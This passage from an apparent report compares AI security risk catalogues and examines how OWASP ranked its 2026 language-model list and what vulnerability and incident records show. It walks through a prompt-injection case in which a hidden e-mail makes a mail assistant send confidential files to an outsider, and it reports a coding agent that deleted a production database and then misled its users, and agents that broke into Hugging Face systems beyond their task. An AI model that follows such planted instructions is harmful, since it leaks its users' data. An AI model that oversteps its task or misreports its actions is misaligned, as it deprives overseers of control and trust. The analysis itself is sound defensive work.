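A small team may prefer to start with the assets whose loss would harm it most. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) first assess how bad it would be to lose or expose each asset. They then judge how likely each loss is in that system by drawing attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it. They tried the method on a personal assistant built with OpenClaw and calculated how much two controls reduced the risk: restricting the agent's network access and giving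 it only the permissions it needed. Both reduced the risk by limiting the damage a successful injection could do.

For the mail assistant, the tree might start with "project files reach a competitor" and branch into the mail tool, image links and the log. The resulting list is shorter than MAESTRO's, but it leaves out any threat to an asset that nobody thought to include.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

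OWASP's agent list collects threats that many agents share, which saves a team some of this work. The definitions and examples below follow *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by one of the list's leaders. "ASI" stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that wrote the list.

| Entry | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's goal with an attacker's | An e-mail turns a request for a summary into an order to send out the whole thread |
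| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | An agent told to "clean old items" deletes valid records |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent acquires or passes on more authority than its task needs | A powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent, and an attacker uses that agent to delete code |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A corrupted tool, model, prompt or outside agent changes what the agent does | Text returned by a code-hosting tool leads the agent to delete a code repository |
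| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | A web page gets an agent to download and run a script |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in memory or a document store affects later work | Text planted in an assistant's memory distorts its answers weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without proper checks on the sender or content | A fake agent joins a group under a copied description and alters its instructions |
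| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | A false alarm leads defence agents to shut down a healthy network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker exploits people's excessive trust in an agent's output | A finance employee approves a fraudulent payment that the assistant described as verified |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts like a hostile insider | A coding agent deletes a production database |

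The list partly fills the gap in ATLAS on agents that pass work to one another, because a tester can use ASI07 to record a planted instruction that a mail-reading agent passes to a payments agent. Checking the sender's identity would not stop this attack, because the message does come from the mail-reading agent. The payments agent's developers would have to check the message's content as well, which the definition of ASI07 also covers.

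The candidates came largely from OWASP's own earlier work. From February 2025, the initiative published a taxonomy of threats to agents, a guide to threat modelling and other documents, and it based the Top 10 on these. Sotiropoulos says the method combined real incidents and exploits with experts' views. The group then published a draft for comment, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, reports thousands of comments. The group consulted NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, JPMorgan, Airbus, Microsoft and the pest-control company Rentokil, among others, so not all the reviewers sold security products. The list's review board included members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and other organisations.

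OWASP has explained the order of the entries much less fully. On the list's web page, OWASP (2025) calls them the "most critical" risks, and SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* calls the list a "ranking". Neither the press release nor the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues mentions a vote, a formula or a reason for putting goal hijack first. The press release highlights the first three entries, perhaps because the group considered them the most important. That is weak support for treating ASI04 as worse than ASI05, so a company would do better to use the numbers only as labels.

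In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name cases for six of the ten entries but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, although they insist that the risks are not theoretical. Not every named case is a criminal attack. EchoLeak, their example for ASI01, was a demonstration by researchers, and the Auto-GPT case under ASI05 came from a security company, Positive Security.

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agent security links nearly every category of agent risk to numbered vulnerabilities, vendor warnings or reports of breaches. The previous year's edition mostly described plausible threats.

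### The model as component and as actor

OWASP now has two lists that could apply to the same product, and its project leaders separate them by what the model does. The 2026 language-model list covers the model as a component inside an application. The agentic list covers the risks once the model becomes "an actor", with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream effects. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes their explanation.

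This distinction is easy to apply to a simple product. The model is a component if an assistant drafts a reply and an employee decides whether to copy it into an e-mail, but an actor if the assistant searches the mailbox, chooses a recipient and sends the reply. Even if the text is identical, a mistake in the second case reaches the recipient before anyone has read it.

The lists do not follow this division, however. The language-model list includes excessive agency, although this threat applies only to systems that act. The project leaders also justify its misinformation entry partly by pointing out that model outputs now trigger tool calls and authorise actions. OWASP maps prompt injection, the first entry on the language-model list, to six of the ten agentic entries.

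Copilot is a borderline case of a system that takes actions, since it could not send a message, but OWASP uses EchoLeak to illustrate ASI01. Sotiropoulos's slides describe a variant in which the agent sends the stolen correspondence itself, which makes it a clearer case.

A company with an agent should therefore use both lists, because an agent still contains a model. A developer who looked only at the agentic list might miss, for example, the language-model list's entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that many retrieval systems search. OWASP has mapped the 2026 language-model list to the agentic one.

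### One e-mail in six schemes

Suppose an outsider sends an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions. When the employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail, the assistant reads the message, follows the instructions, finds confidential project files and e-mails them to the outsider. The six schemes would classify the event as follows.

| Scheme | Closest entry | Other entries that fit |
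|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | Compromising connected resources |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) | LLM Prompt Crafting, Data from AI Services, AI Agent Tool Invocation, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| OWASP list for language-model applications, 2026 | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency |
| OWASP list for agents | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation, ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
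| STRIDE | I, information disclosure | E, elevation of privilege |
| MAESTRO, 2025 version | Agent goal manipulation (layer 7) | Agent tool misuse (layer 7), data exfiltration (layer 2) |

The ATLAS entries follow the attack in order. The outsider writes the text and gets it into the prompt. The assistant then collects the files, which fits MITRE's *Data from AI Services*, the technique for attackers who use an organisation's own AI services to gather sensitive information. Finally, the assistant e-mails the files out, which MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* specifically includes. The same call to the mail tool also fits MITRE's broader *AI Agent Tool Invocation* technique, so two technique numbers can describe one action.

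ASI03 fits if the assistant had access to files that a mail summary did not require. If it had only the access it needed and misused that, ASI02 fits better. The STRIDE letter depends on which part of the system the analyst examines. The main letter is I because confidential data reached an outsider, but E also applies because the assistant acted on a stranger's text with the employee's permissions.

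Changing one detail of the attack at a time shows what each scheme's categories are based on. If the hidden instructions tell the assistant to delete the files instead of sending them, the attack no longer involves information disclosure, so its STRIDE letter becomes D, for denial of service, or T, for tampering. In the NIST index, the attack moves from privacy to availability or integrity. ASI01 and ASI02 still apply, because the attacker still took over the agent and misused one of its tools.

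Now suppose that the same files leak because of a malicious mail tool instead of a malicious e-mail. In a similar case reported by Help Net Security, the publisher of postmark-mcp, a package that connected agents to a mail service, released 15 clean versions before adding a line that secretly sent data out. The closest agentic entry becomes ASI04, and the supply-chain entry replaces prompt injection on the language-model list. The STRIDE category is still I, and the ATLAS exfiltration technique still applies because MITRE's definition covers both malicious tools and legitimate ones that an attacker has misused.

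So the entries describe different parts of the same event. Excessive agency is a cause, since the assistant could send files to strangers although its task was to summarise mail. Prompt injection is the route the attacker took, and sensitive information disclosure is the consequence. OWASP's language-model list includes all three because each can be repaired differently. The developer could remove the assistant's permission to send mail, separate outside text from instructions as far as possible, or keep the project files out of the assistant's reach.

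Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, tried to avoid such overlaps with a simpler scheme for security staff who are not AI specialists. They work at Japan's AI Safety Institute and the government agency that hosts it. They sort attacks into eleven types by technical method and record each attack's impact separately. The e-mail attack would therefore be classed as prompt injection, with information leakage as its impact. They object that the NIST index lists "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" separately, because they consider these the same attack with different objectives.

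Their correspondence tables show how much detail a simpler scheme loses. The single type "prompt injection" matches six NIST classes and four ATLAS techniques. It covers both a customer who types a malicious request and a stranger who sends an e-mail. A company might stop the customer by closing their account, but not the stranger. The eleven types also leave out excessive agency, because giving an assistant too many permissions is not a method of attack.

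Kiribuchi and colleagues also left blanks in their tables where a catalogue had no matching entry, which helps testers find its gaps. They found no NIST class for code injection or for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker uses further training to change a model's behaviour. They also found no ATLAS match for adversarial fine-tuning or for inferring general properties of the training data. These comparisons date from 2025, and MITRE has since added many techniques to ATLAS, so a blank is now only a reason to check the current version.

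### Failures without an attacker

The mail assistant can also leak files without an attacker. If an employee asks it to send the project files to "Anna" and it chooses a customer of that name instead of a colleague, the files leave the company as they did in the attack.

NIST's taxonomy excludes this failure because there is no adversary, and ATLAS has no suitable technique because its techniques describe what adversaries do. The outcome fits STRIDE's information disclosure category, but a team that asked only what an attacker could do at each point in the diagram would probably miss it. The team would need to ask what could go wrong at each point, whoever caused it.

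The failure fits OWASP's lists more easily. Sensitive information disclosure describes the result, excessive agency describes the permissions that allowed it, and neither requires an attacker. ASI02 may also fit, because "send it to Anna" is an ambiguous prompt. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI02 as covering misuse that results from ambiguous prompts, excessive privilege or poisoned inputs. A filter for malicious text would not have prevented the failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* points out that in many of the most damaging scenarios, the agent does something it was technically allowed to do.

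The language-model list has an entry for false output, called misinformation, but in the agentic list the classification of false output depends on its consequences. If one agent wrongly reports an attack and others shut down the network, the event belongs under ASI08. Sotiropoulos says the false alarm in his example could come from an attacker or from a hallucination, meaning a model's plausible but unfounded output. The definition of ASI09, however, requires an attacker who exploits people's trust, so it does not quite cover a finance employee who makes a wrong payment because the assistant got an invoice wrong without any attacker's involvement. The company loses the same money with or without an attacker, and a second check on large payments could have prevented the loss in both cases.

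Drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour, is harder to place because there may be no single event to classify. It may happen because the system's inputs have changed or because the agent has stored misleading notes from earlier tasks. An assistant that used to ask before sending attachments might ask less and less often, until an employee notices after several months. Sotiropoulos mentions behavioural drift as one cause of rogue agents and recommends monitoring for it. A company could file a serious case under ASI10, but "rogue agent" seems too strong a term for an assistant that has become slightly careless.

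ASI10 also shows that an entry written about attackers can cover other failures. Its short definition refers to "compromised or malicious agents", but its example is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database. In Sotiropoulos's account, nobody had compromised the agent. It generated a maintenance task that nobody had requested, ran a destructive command and then gave misleading replies about what had happened. Most of the remedies for a hijacked agent, such as tight permissions and human approval for deletions, would have helped here too, but searching for an intruder would have wasted time.

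One response is to add safety to a security catalogue. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) define security as protecting a system from unauthorised use and attack, and safety as helping it behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. They rate existing catalogues on seven dimensions. On content safety, they fault OWASP's lists as well as ATLAS, and credit NIST with partial coverage. They give their own framework a "Yes" on all seven dimensions.

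Even this framework has no obvious place for the Replit deletion. Its first component lists attackers' objectives and techniques, and its second lists 25 categories of harmful content. No attacker was directing the coding agent, and the main damage came from a command, not from offensive or dangerous content. Chang and colleagues define safety broadly enough to include reliability, but a list of harmful content covers only part of that definition.

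*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without a human attacker. Cross calls this an example of supply-chain risk, which would put it under ASI04. But that entry covers corrupted components that affect an agent, and here the agents attacked a company that supplies components to others. ASI10 fits OpenAI's case better because its agents went beyond their task. ASI02 or ASI03 would also apply if the agents misused tools or credentials.

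Hugging Face would classify the same event differently. AI agents carried out the break-in, but the target was Hugging Face's production systems, so its security staff could treat much of the break-in as a conventional intrusion and use ATT&CK instead of a catalogue for AI systems.

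## How did OWASP put its 2026 top ten in order?

OWASP ordered its 2026 list for language-model applications by combining a vote among practitioners, which carried three quarters of the weight, with a count of recorded flaws and failures. OWASP has explained this order more fully than that of its agent list. But neither its press release nor the detailed trade reports give a formula, and the most obvious formula would not have put prompt injection first.

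### The ten entries and their ranks

Eric (2026, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*) checked the new list against OWASP's official document and found that it covers the same ten subjects as the 2025 edition in a different order. The definitions below draw on that article, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

| Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Entry | Definition |
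|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Personal data, trade secrets or passwords reach people who should not have them |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | A model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs does damage |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is corrupt or unreliable |
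| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data used for training, further training or retrieval |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Unlimited use lets someone stop the service, run up the bill or copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False but credible output leads a person or a program to act on it |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users obtain instructions or other material that only the model should see |
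| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the retrieval layer let someone plant false results or learn about other customers' documents |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

The eighth entry was called "system prompt leakage" in 2025. OWASP widened it because developers often give the model other text hidden from the user besides its standing instructions, such as descriptions of the available tools and passages from internal policies.

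OWASP's document also contains a diagram that sorts the ten entries by their part in an attack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes it as a target with three rings. The outer ring contains the ways in: prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains conditions that make a successful attack worse, such as excessive agency and improper output handling. The harms are at the centre and consist of sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation. According to DCOD, broken outlines mark entries that can belong in more than one ring. For example, excessive agency can start an attack if the assistant calls a tool that somebody has already compromised.

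The ranking therefore puts causes and their effects in the same list, so it makes little sense to ask whether prompt injection or the leak it leads to is the more important threat. Eric concludes from the diagram that no single entry is the right one for every company to fix first, and that each company should start with the harm it can least tolerate. This seems sensible, because a tax office whose chatbot gives people filing deadlines may be harmed more by the seventh entry than by the first.

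### The candidates and the voters

OWASP added no new entries in 2026. According to Help Net Security, it put several newer risks under existing entries instead. Prompt injection now covers instructions hidden in images or audio, and data and model poisoning covers attacks on fine-tuning (further training).

OWASP must have considered more than ten candidates. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection, which OWASP ranked first, would not have made the top ten on the records alone. If so, ten or more other categories had at least as many records, but the published list has only nine other entries, so OWASP left off at least one of those categories. The press coverage does not name it.

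The number of voters is also unclear. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the most detailed of the trade accounts, mentions hundreds of practitioners, and OWASP's press release mentions hundreds of experts who contributed. OWASP has publicized larger figures for other groups. In 2024, it said the whole project had over 500 experts, and in September 2026 it announced 30,000 members, who are LinkedIn members.

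None of these accounts explains how the ballot worked. Voters might have ranked all the candidates, scored each one out of ten, or named the few that worried them most. The method can change the result. If each voter names only three threats, a threat that everyone considers the fourth worst gets no votes, but it would do well if they ranked the whole list. The accounts also don't break the voters down by employer, so nobody outside the project can check whether people who sell protection against a threat were more likely to vote for it.

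### The records

ReversingLabs, a software security company, gives the fullest description of how OWASP used the records, based partly on what Steve Wilson said. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. It then built programs called classifiers to read each record and assign it to a category. They could sort 6,639 records, or 86 per cent. The other 1,075 did not contain enough detail.

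OWASP and the trade press call all of these records incidents, but the collection draws on vulnerability databases, which also list flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak.

The total also doesn't show how many records each entry had. DCOD writes that prompt injection almost disappears from the public databases, which is a stronger claim than the reported result supports. If the classifiers put each record in one category, the category in eleventh place could have had as many as 603 records (6,639 divided by 11), or only five. Either count would put prompt injection outside the top ten, but a company would have much more reason to worry about it at 603 than at five.

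The accuracy of the classifiers matters for the same reason. If they had put one record in ten in the wrong category, about 660 records would have been misplaced, more than prompt injection could have had in total. The 1,075 records that OWASP could not sort also outnumber that maximum. Leaving them out did no harm if they were spread over the categories in much the same way as the rest, but a short notice that an assistant "may disclose information" could easily concern a prompt injection without mentioning it.

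Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs do not report how accurate the classifiers were, how many records fell under each entry, or whether one record could count towards several entries. If each record could count only once, a case in which a malicious e-mail made an assistant leak data would have been filed under either prompt injection (the cause) or sensitive information disclosure (the harm). Filing most such cases by harm would have raised the count for sensitive information disclosure and lowered the count for prompt injection.

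### Why the vote counted for three quarters

The project's leaders gave more weight to the vote because they regard the list as a product of consensus. Help Net Security quotes them as saying that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of the people who do the work. They wanted the records to be able to move an entry when the evidence differed greatly from what voters believed, but not to determine the whole order.

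This is a fair reason for giving the vote more than half the weight. The records come from sources that were not set up to compare threats to language-model applications, and practitioners may know of attacks on their customers that never became public. But it does not explain why the vote got 75 per cent rather than 60 or 90. That choice also seems to have been a judgement, and it would matter less if OWASP had shown how the order changes under other weights.

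### Does the arithmetic give the published order?

The simplest way to combine two rankings is to average each entry's places in them. With OWASP's weights, the formula would be:

score = 0.75 × place in the vote + 0.25 × place in the records

The entry with the lowest score would come first. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but missed the top ten in the records, so it was eleventh at best there. Its score would therefore be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, with another 0.25 for each place below eleventh.

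The places of the other entries have to be inferred. Invicti calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry on which the vote and the records fully agree, and Infosecurity Magazine also reports a close match. The entry finished second overall, so it was probably second in both. Excessive agency is harder to place. Invicti later says that the vote and the records agree most clearly on this entry, which does not fit well with its earlier statement, though Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity makes the same claim about excessive agency in OWASP's press release. Either way, the entry's two places were probably close together, and the table below assumes third in both. Invicti puts misinformation near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the records, so the table assumes ninth in the vote and first in the records.

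| Entry | Place in the vote | Place in the records | Score | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 2.0 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) | 3.0 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 1 (reported) | 11 (best possible) | 3.5 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 7.0 | 7 |

On these assumptions, sensitive information disclosure would come first and prompt injection no higher than third. Misinformation's score is consistent with its published rank, but working out its rank from the scores would require those of all the other entries.

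Other assumptions do not easily reconcile the formula with prompt injection's first place. The entry that came second in the vote would score less than 3.5, and so beat prompt injection, unless it came eighth or lower in the records. Under the formula, then, neither sensitive information disclosure nor excessive agency could have come second in the vote if its places in the vote and the records were as close as the reports suggest. Giving the records a somewhat smaller weight would not change much. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, prompt injection would stay first only if the records counted for less than a tenth of the score.

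OWASP therefore probably did not average places. It may have averaged scores, which, unlike places, show how far apart two threats are. Suppose that prompt injection got 100 points out of 100 in the vote and 5 in the records, while sensitive information disclosure got 70 and 80. With the vote weighted at 75% and the records at 25%, prompt injection would come first, with 76.25 points to 72.5. If sensitive information disclosure had got 90 points in the vote, it would have come first with 87.5. With these weights, prompt injection stays ahead as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the records.

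In a weighted average, the stated weights may not reflect the real influence of each part. If voters gave every entry between 60 and 80 points, the vote could separate two entries by at most 15 points after weighting. If the scores from the records ran from 0 to 100, they could separate two entries by up to 25. The records would then often determine the order, despite carrying only a quarter of the weight. How much the records counted therefore depends on how OWASP put the two sets of scores on a common scale.

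Another possibility is that the project's leaders adjusted the result. Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of the defence effect, OWASP's term for a low count caused by strong defence. ReversingLabs writes that the balance between vote and records determined every final rank. These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the weighted totals put prompt injection first, the defence effect explains its low count but not its rank. If they did not, somebody must have decided to discount the records for this entry.

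Help Net Security and ReversingLabs both report that a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry by "a tier". OWASP might have sorted the candidates into broad bands and then moved some up or down based on the records. But prompt injection's low count would then have been a reason to move it down, and it stayed where it was.

Several of these methods could have produced the published order, so a company cannot work out how the list would change with different weights. For example, a company that trusts records more than OWASP does might want to give them half of the total weight. To do that, it would need the vote and record scores for every candidate, including those that missed the list.

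### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Unbounded consumption, excessive agency and misinformation rose, and improper output handling fell. The other six entries kept their 2025 order relative to each other. Supply chain and poisoning each slipped one place only because excessive agency passed them.

Some press coverage of these changes is wrong or unclear. Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list, but it rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four, as Invicti's own summary shows. ReversingLabs writes that misinformation and unbounded consumption moved up to the sixth and seventh spots, which suggests that misinformation is sixth, when it is seventh. The table above uses the order in an article SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP, and Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine give the same order.

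ReversingLabs also reports that OWASP expanded the entry on embedding weaknesses to include software that automatically fetches links. Invicti lists that change under improper output handling and says the scope of the embedding entry didn't change. Invicti is probably right, because ReversingLabs supports its claim with a remark from the security engineer Advait Patel that is about output handling.

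The three rises have different explanations. Help Net Security attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to voters' growing worry about exhausted budgets and computing power. An attacker can send a cheap request that is expensive for the victim to process, particularly when the model reasons at length or calls many tools. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. Even without an attacker, an agent caught in a loop can use up a month's budget. Limiting the number of requests would not prevent this, so Cohen recommends limits on an agent's steps, tool calls and spending.

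The vote and the records gave similar results for excessive agency, which rose three places. Jeremy London of Keeper Security says it rose because most early applications were simple chat interfaces, whereas agents with memory, tools and access to files had become normal by 2026. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text despite the rise, and concludes that a danger people already knew about had begun to appear in practice.

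Larry Maccherone of Lumenize is sceptical about the new rank. He argues that an AI system can repair its own security flaws only if it has enough freedom to act, so restricting it may make it less secure. This is a reasonable warning against removing permissions indiscriminately, but a weak objection to the entry itself. A repair agent needs permission to change code, so that permission is not excessive, whereas permission to read the payroll would be.

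Misinformation is the only entry whose rise the reports attribute mainly to the records. Invicti writes that the evidence was strong enough to shift entries in two places, then discusses prompt injection and misinformation. But prompt injection did not move, so the records demonstrably raised only misinformation, from near the bottom of the vote to seventh.

Cyber Security News therefore exaggerates when it describes the 2026 list as "directly grounded" in the 7,714 records. The voters put prompt injection first, and they probably put the next two entries close to their final positions. On the records alone, prompt injection would not be on the list, so a supplier would be wrong to tell customers that its product stops "the top threat in an analysis of 7,714 incidents".

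The ranks cannot show why improper output handling fell. Invicti and Patel both say it fell because everything above it became more urgent, but hidden context exposure and the embedding entry overtook it even though each also moved down one place. The voters may have become less worried about output handling, or the records may have contained few cases of it.

That fall could be a problem for a company that works through the list from top to bottom. OWASP has widened the entry to cover software that automatically loads outside material mentioned in a model's answer, which is how the data got out in EchoLeak. The company would deal with that route last, although closing it might stop an attack that began with the first entry and ended with the second.

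An entry's rank can change between the two editions because practitioners changed their minds, because OWASP changed its method by adding the records, or because OWASP changed what the entry covers. A reader would need the result of the 2026 vote on its own to separate the first two causes.

### The earlier editions and the list for web applications

OWASP made all its earlier lists for language-model applications by expert vote. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project drew up the first list. Before the 2025 edition, which came out in November 2024, the project surveyed application security specialists. Malware News quotes Wilson as wanting to hear about emerging risks "that may not be showing up in our data". The project evidently had some data by then, but Wilson says 2026 was the first time it had enough to influence the decisions.

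Votes alone had already changed the order considerably. Between 2023 and 2025, sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth to second, and output handling fell from second to fifth. Output handling's further fall to tenth in 2026 therefore continued a decline that began before OWASP gave the records any weight.

Voting was the only practical method in 2023, and it can include threats too new to have left records. But the earlier lists influence the voters. Many practitioners have learned about the field from OWASP, and their employers buy tools and plan tests around its entries. Someone who has spent two years working on the top-ranked threat is likely to consider it important. Prompt injection may well deserve first place in all three editions, but the third vote confirms the first less strongly than it would if the voters had never seen the list.

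OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications combines data and opinion differently. It draws most of its entries from the results of software tests and reserves some places for a survey of practitioners. In the 2021 edition, eight categories came from the data and two from the survey. Organisations that test software contributed their results, and OWASP calculated the share of tested applications with at least one flaw of a given type, so an application with a thousand flaws of that type counted the same as an application with one. OWASP included the survey because researchers need time to discover new types of flaw and develop tests for them, so test results mostly reflect what people already know how to find.

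Reserved places let readers see which entries depend on opinion. If OWASP had used this method in 2026, prompt injection could have made the list only through the vote, while misinformation would have had a strong claim to a place based on the data. The combined ranking shows only a number for each. Reserving places is also partly arbitrary, since somebody has to decide how many to reserve. It determines which entries make the list, but not their order.

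The test results also include applications that had no flaw of the type in question, whereas the 7,714 records leave out applications that worked, because people only report problems. If records about agents double in a year, agents may have become more dangerous, or there may be twice as many of them. To use the web list's method for language-model applications, OWASP would need results from comparable tests that many organisations had run on their own products.

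## What do incident and vulnerability records show?

Public records of flaws and incidents show which mistakes people find in AI software and which harms reach the news. They are much less useful for estimating how often attackers succeed. The main sources also record different things, so the most common threat in one may not appear in another.

| Source | What one record stands for | Who supplies it | Main omissions |
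|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies it | One flaw in a product, or in code that several products share | Often the product's supplier, otherwise a researcher or coordinator | Flaws that nobody publishes, including many in hosted services |
| GitHub Security Advisories | One flaw in open-source software | Mainly the software's maintainers | Closed products and hosted services |
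| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Volunteers, mostly using news articles | Events that never became public |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | A cluster of news articles about one event | Language models that sort the news | Events that the news did not cover |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | An incident that an organisation reports in confidence | The organisations themselves | Incidents at organisations that do not take part |

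### How a flaw gets a CVE number

Only organisations authorised by the CVE Program can assign CVE numbers. Many are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. Others are researchers, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first chance to assign a number to the organisation with the most appropriate remit, often the supplier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, get someone else to number it. Getting a number is harder for a researcher whose finding is still private if the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, because the next step is a formal dispute.

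Each vulnerability number covers one flaw that somebody can fix independently of others. Products that contain the same faulty code share a number, but products with the same mistake in separately written code should get separate numbers. A flaw in a toolkit for building agents therefore counts once, however many companies use the toolkit.

Several AI problems fall outside the CVE list. A vulnerability has to be exploitable and to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a chatbot inventing a refund policy on its own doesn't count as one. Getting past an inherently imperfect detection method normally doesn't count either, which may exclude a prompt that slips past a chatbot's filter. Flaws in a company's private assistant should not get CVE numbers if the assistant was never publicly available.

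NIST copies every CVE record into the NVD. It used to add details to all of them, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, but submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to flaws listed in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that the government defines as critical (SecurityWeek, 2026). It still lists the rest, but adds details only if someone successfully requests them. A researcher who searches the NVD's product lists for AI software may therefore miss newer flaws, and a fall in the count could reflect missing details rather than fewer flaws.

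The separate AI Vulnerability Database is too small to fill the gaps. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and describes the database as covering the development of AI systems, not their operation.

### Flaws that a provider fixes alone

When a provider fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install and may never hear about it. The CVE list was designed around installed software. MITRE's older *CVE Counting Rules* included a test of whether a flaw existed only in an online service. The Cloud Security Alliance explained that a flaw generally got a CVE number only if it was in software that customers controlled or could install. The Alliance considered this a poor fit for the growing reliance on cloud services.

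Organisations that assign CVE numbers can no longer refuse one solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI. But the CVE Program only recommends assigning numbers. It recommends publishing flaws that could cause significant harm or that need action from someone other than the supplier. A provider that fixes a leak within hours can decide that neither condition applies. The rules forbid assigning a number to a flaw that nobody has published or is expected to publish.

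Some providers publish more than they have to. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE number even though Microsoft fixed it without customers having to act. SecurityWeek reports that Google Cloud has promised to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws even when customers don't need to do anything, and to tag these "exclusively-hosted-service". A provider that numbers its hosted flaws will look less secure in a count than one that fixes them without publishing them, so buyers should ask each supplier what it publishes before comparing totals.

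### How an event becomes an incident record

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers who submit articles and on editors who decide which ones describe an incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the submissions, about 40 each. Most of them submit articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically, so the reading habits of a small group influence what the database contains. Editors can also treat an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if its causes and harms are similar, as *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains. A repeated attack may therefore add little to the number of incidents.

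The OECD's monitor is more automated. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, partly because of its method. The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count an incident again when a lawsuit brings it back into the news. It also picks up some articles about general trends.

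Both databases miss events that never become news. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass before a database records it. If a company's mail assistant leaks a file, someone has to notice the leak, recognise that the AI system caused it, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the leaks that reached each stage got through it, only one in 64 would end up in the database.

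Nobody knows what share of incidents gets recorded, and the share varies greatly between kinds of harm. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral is likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues say that a credit-scoring model disadvantaging certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be. A leak from a company's mail assistant is probably closer to the credit-scoring case, since the company has little reason to publicise it.

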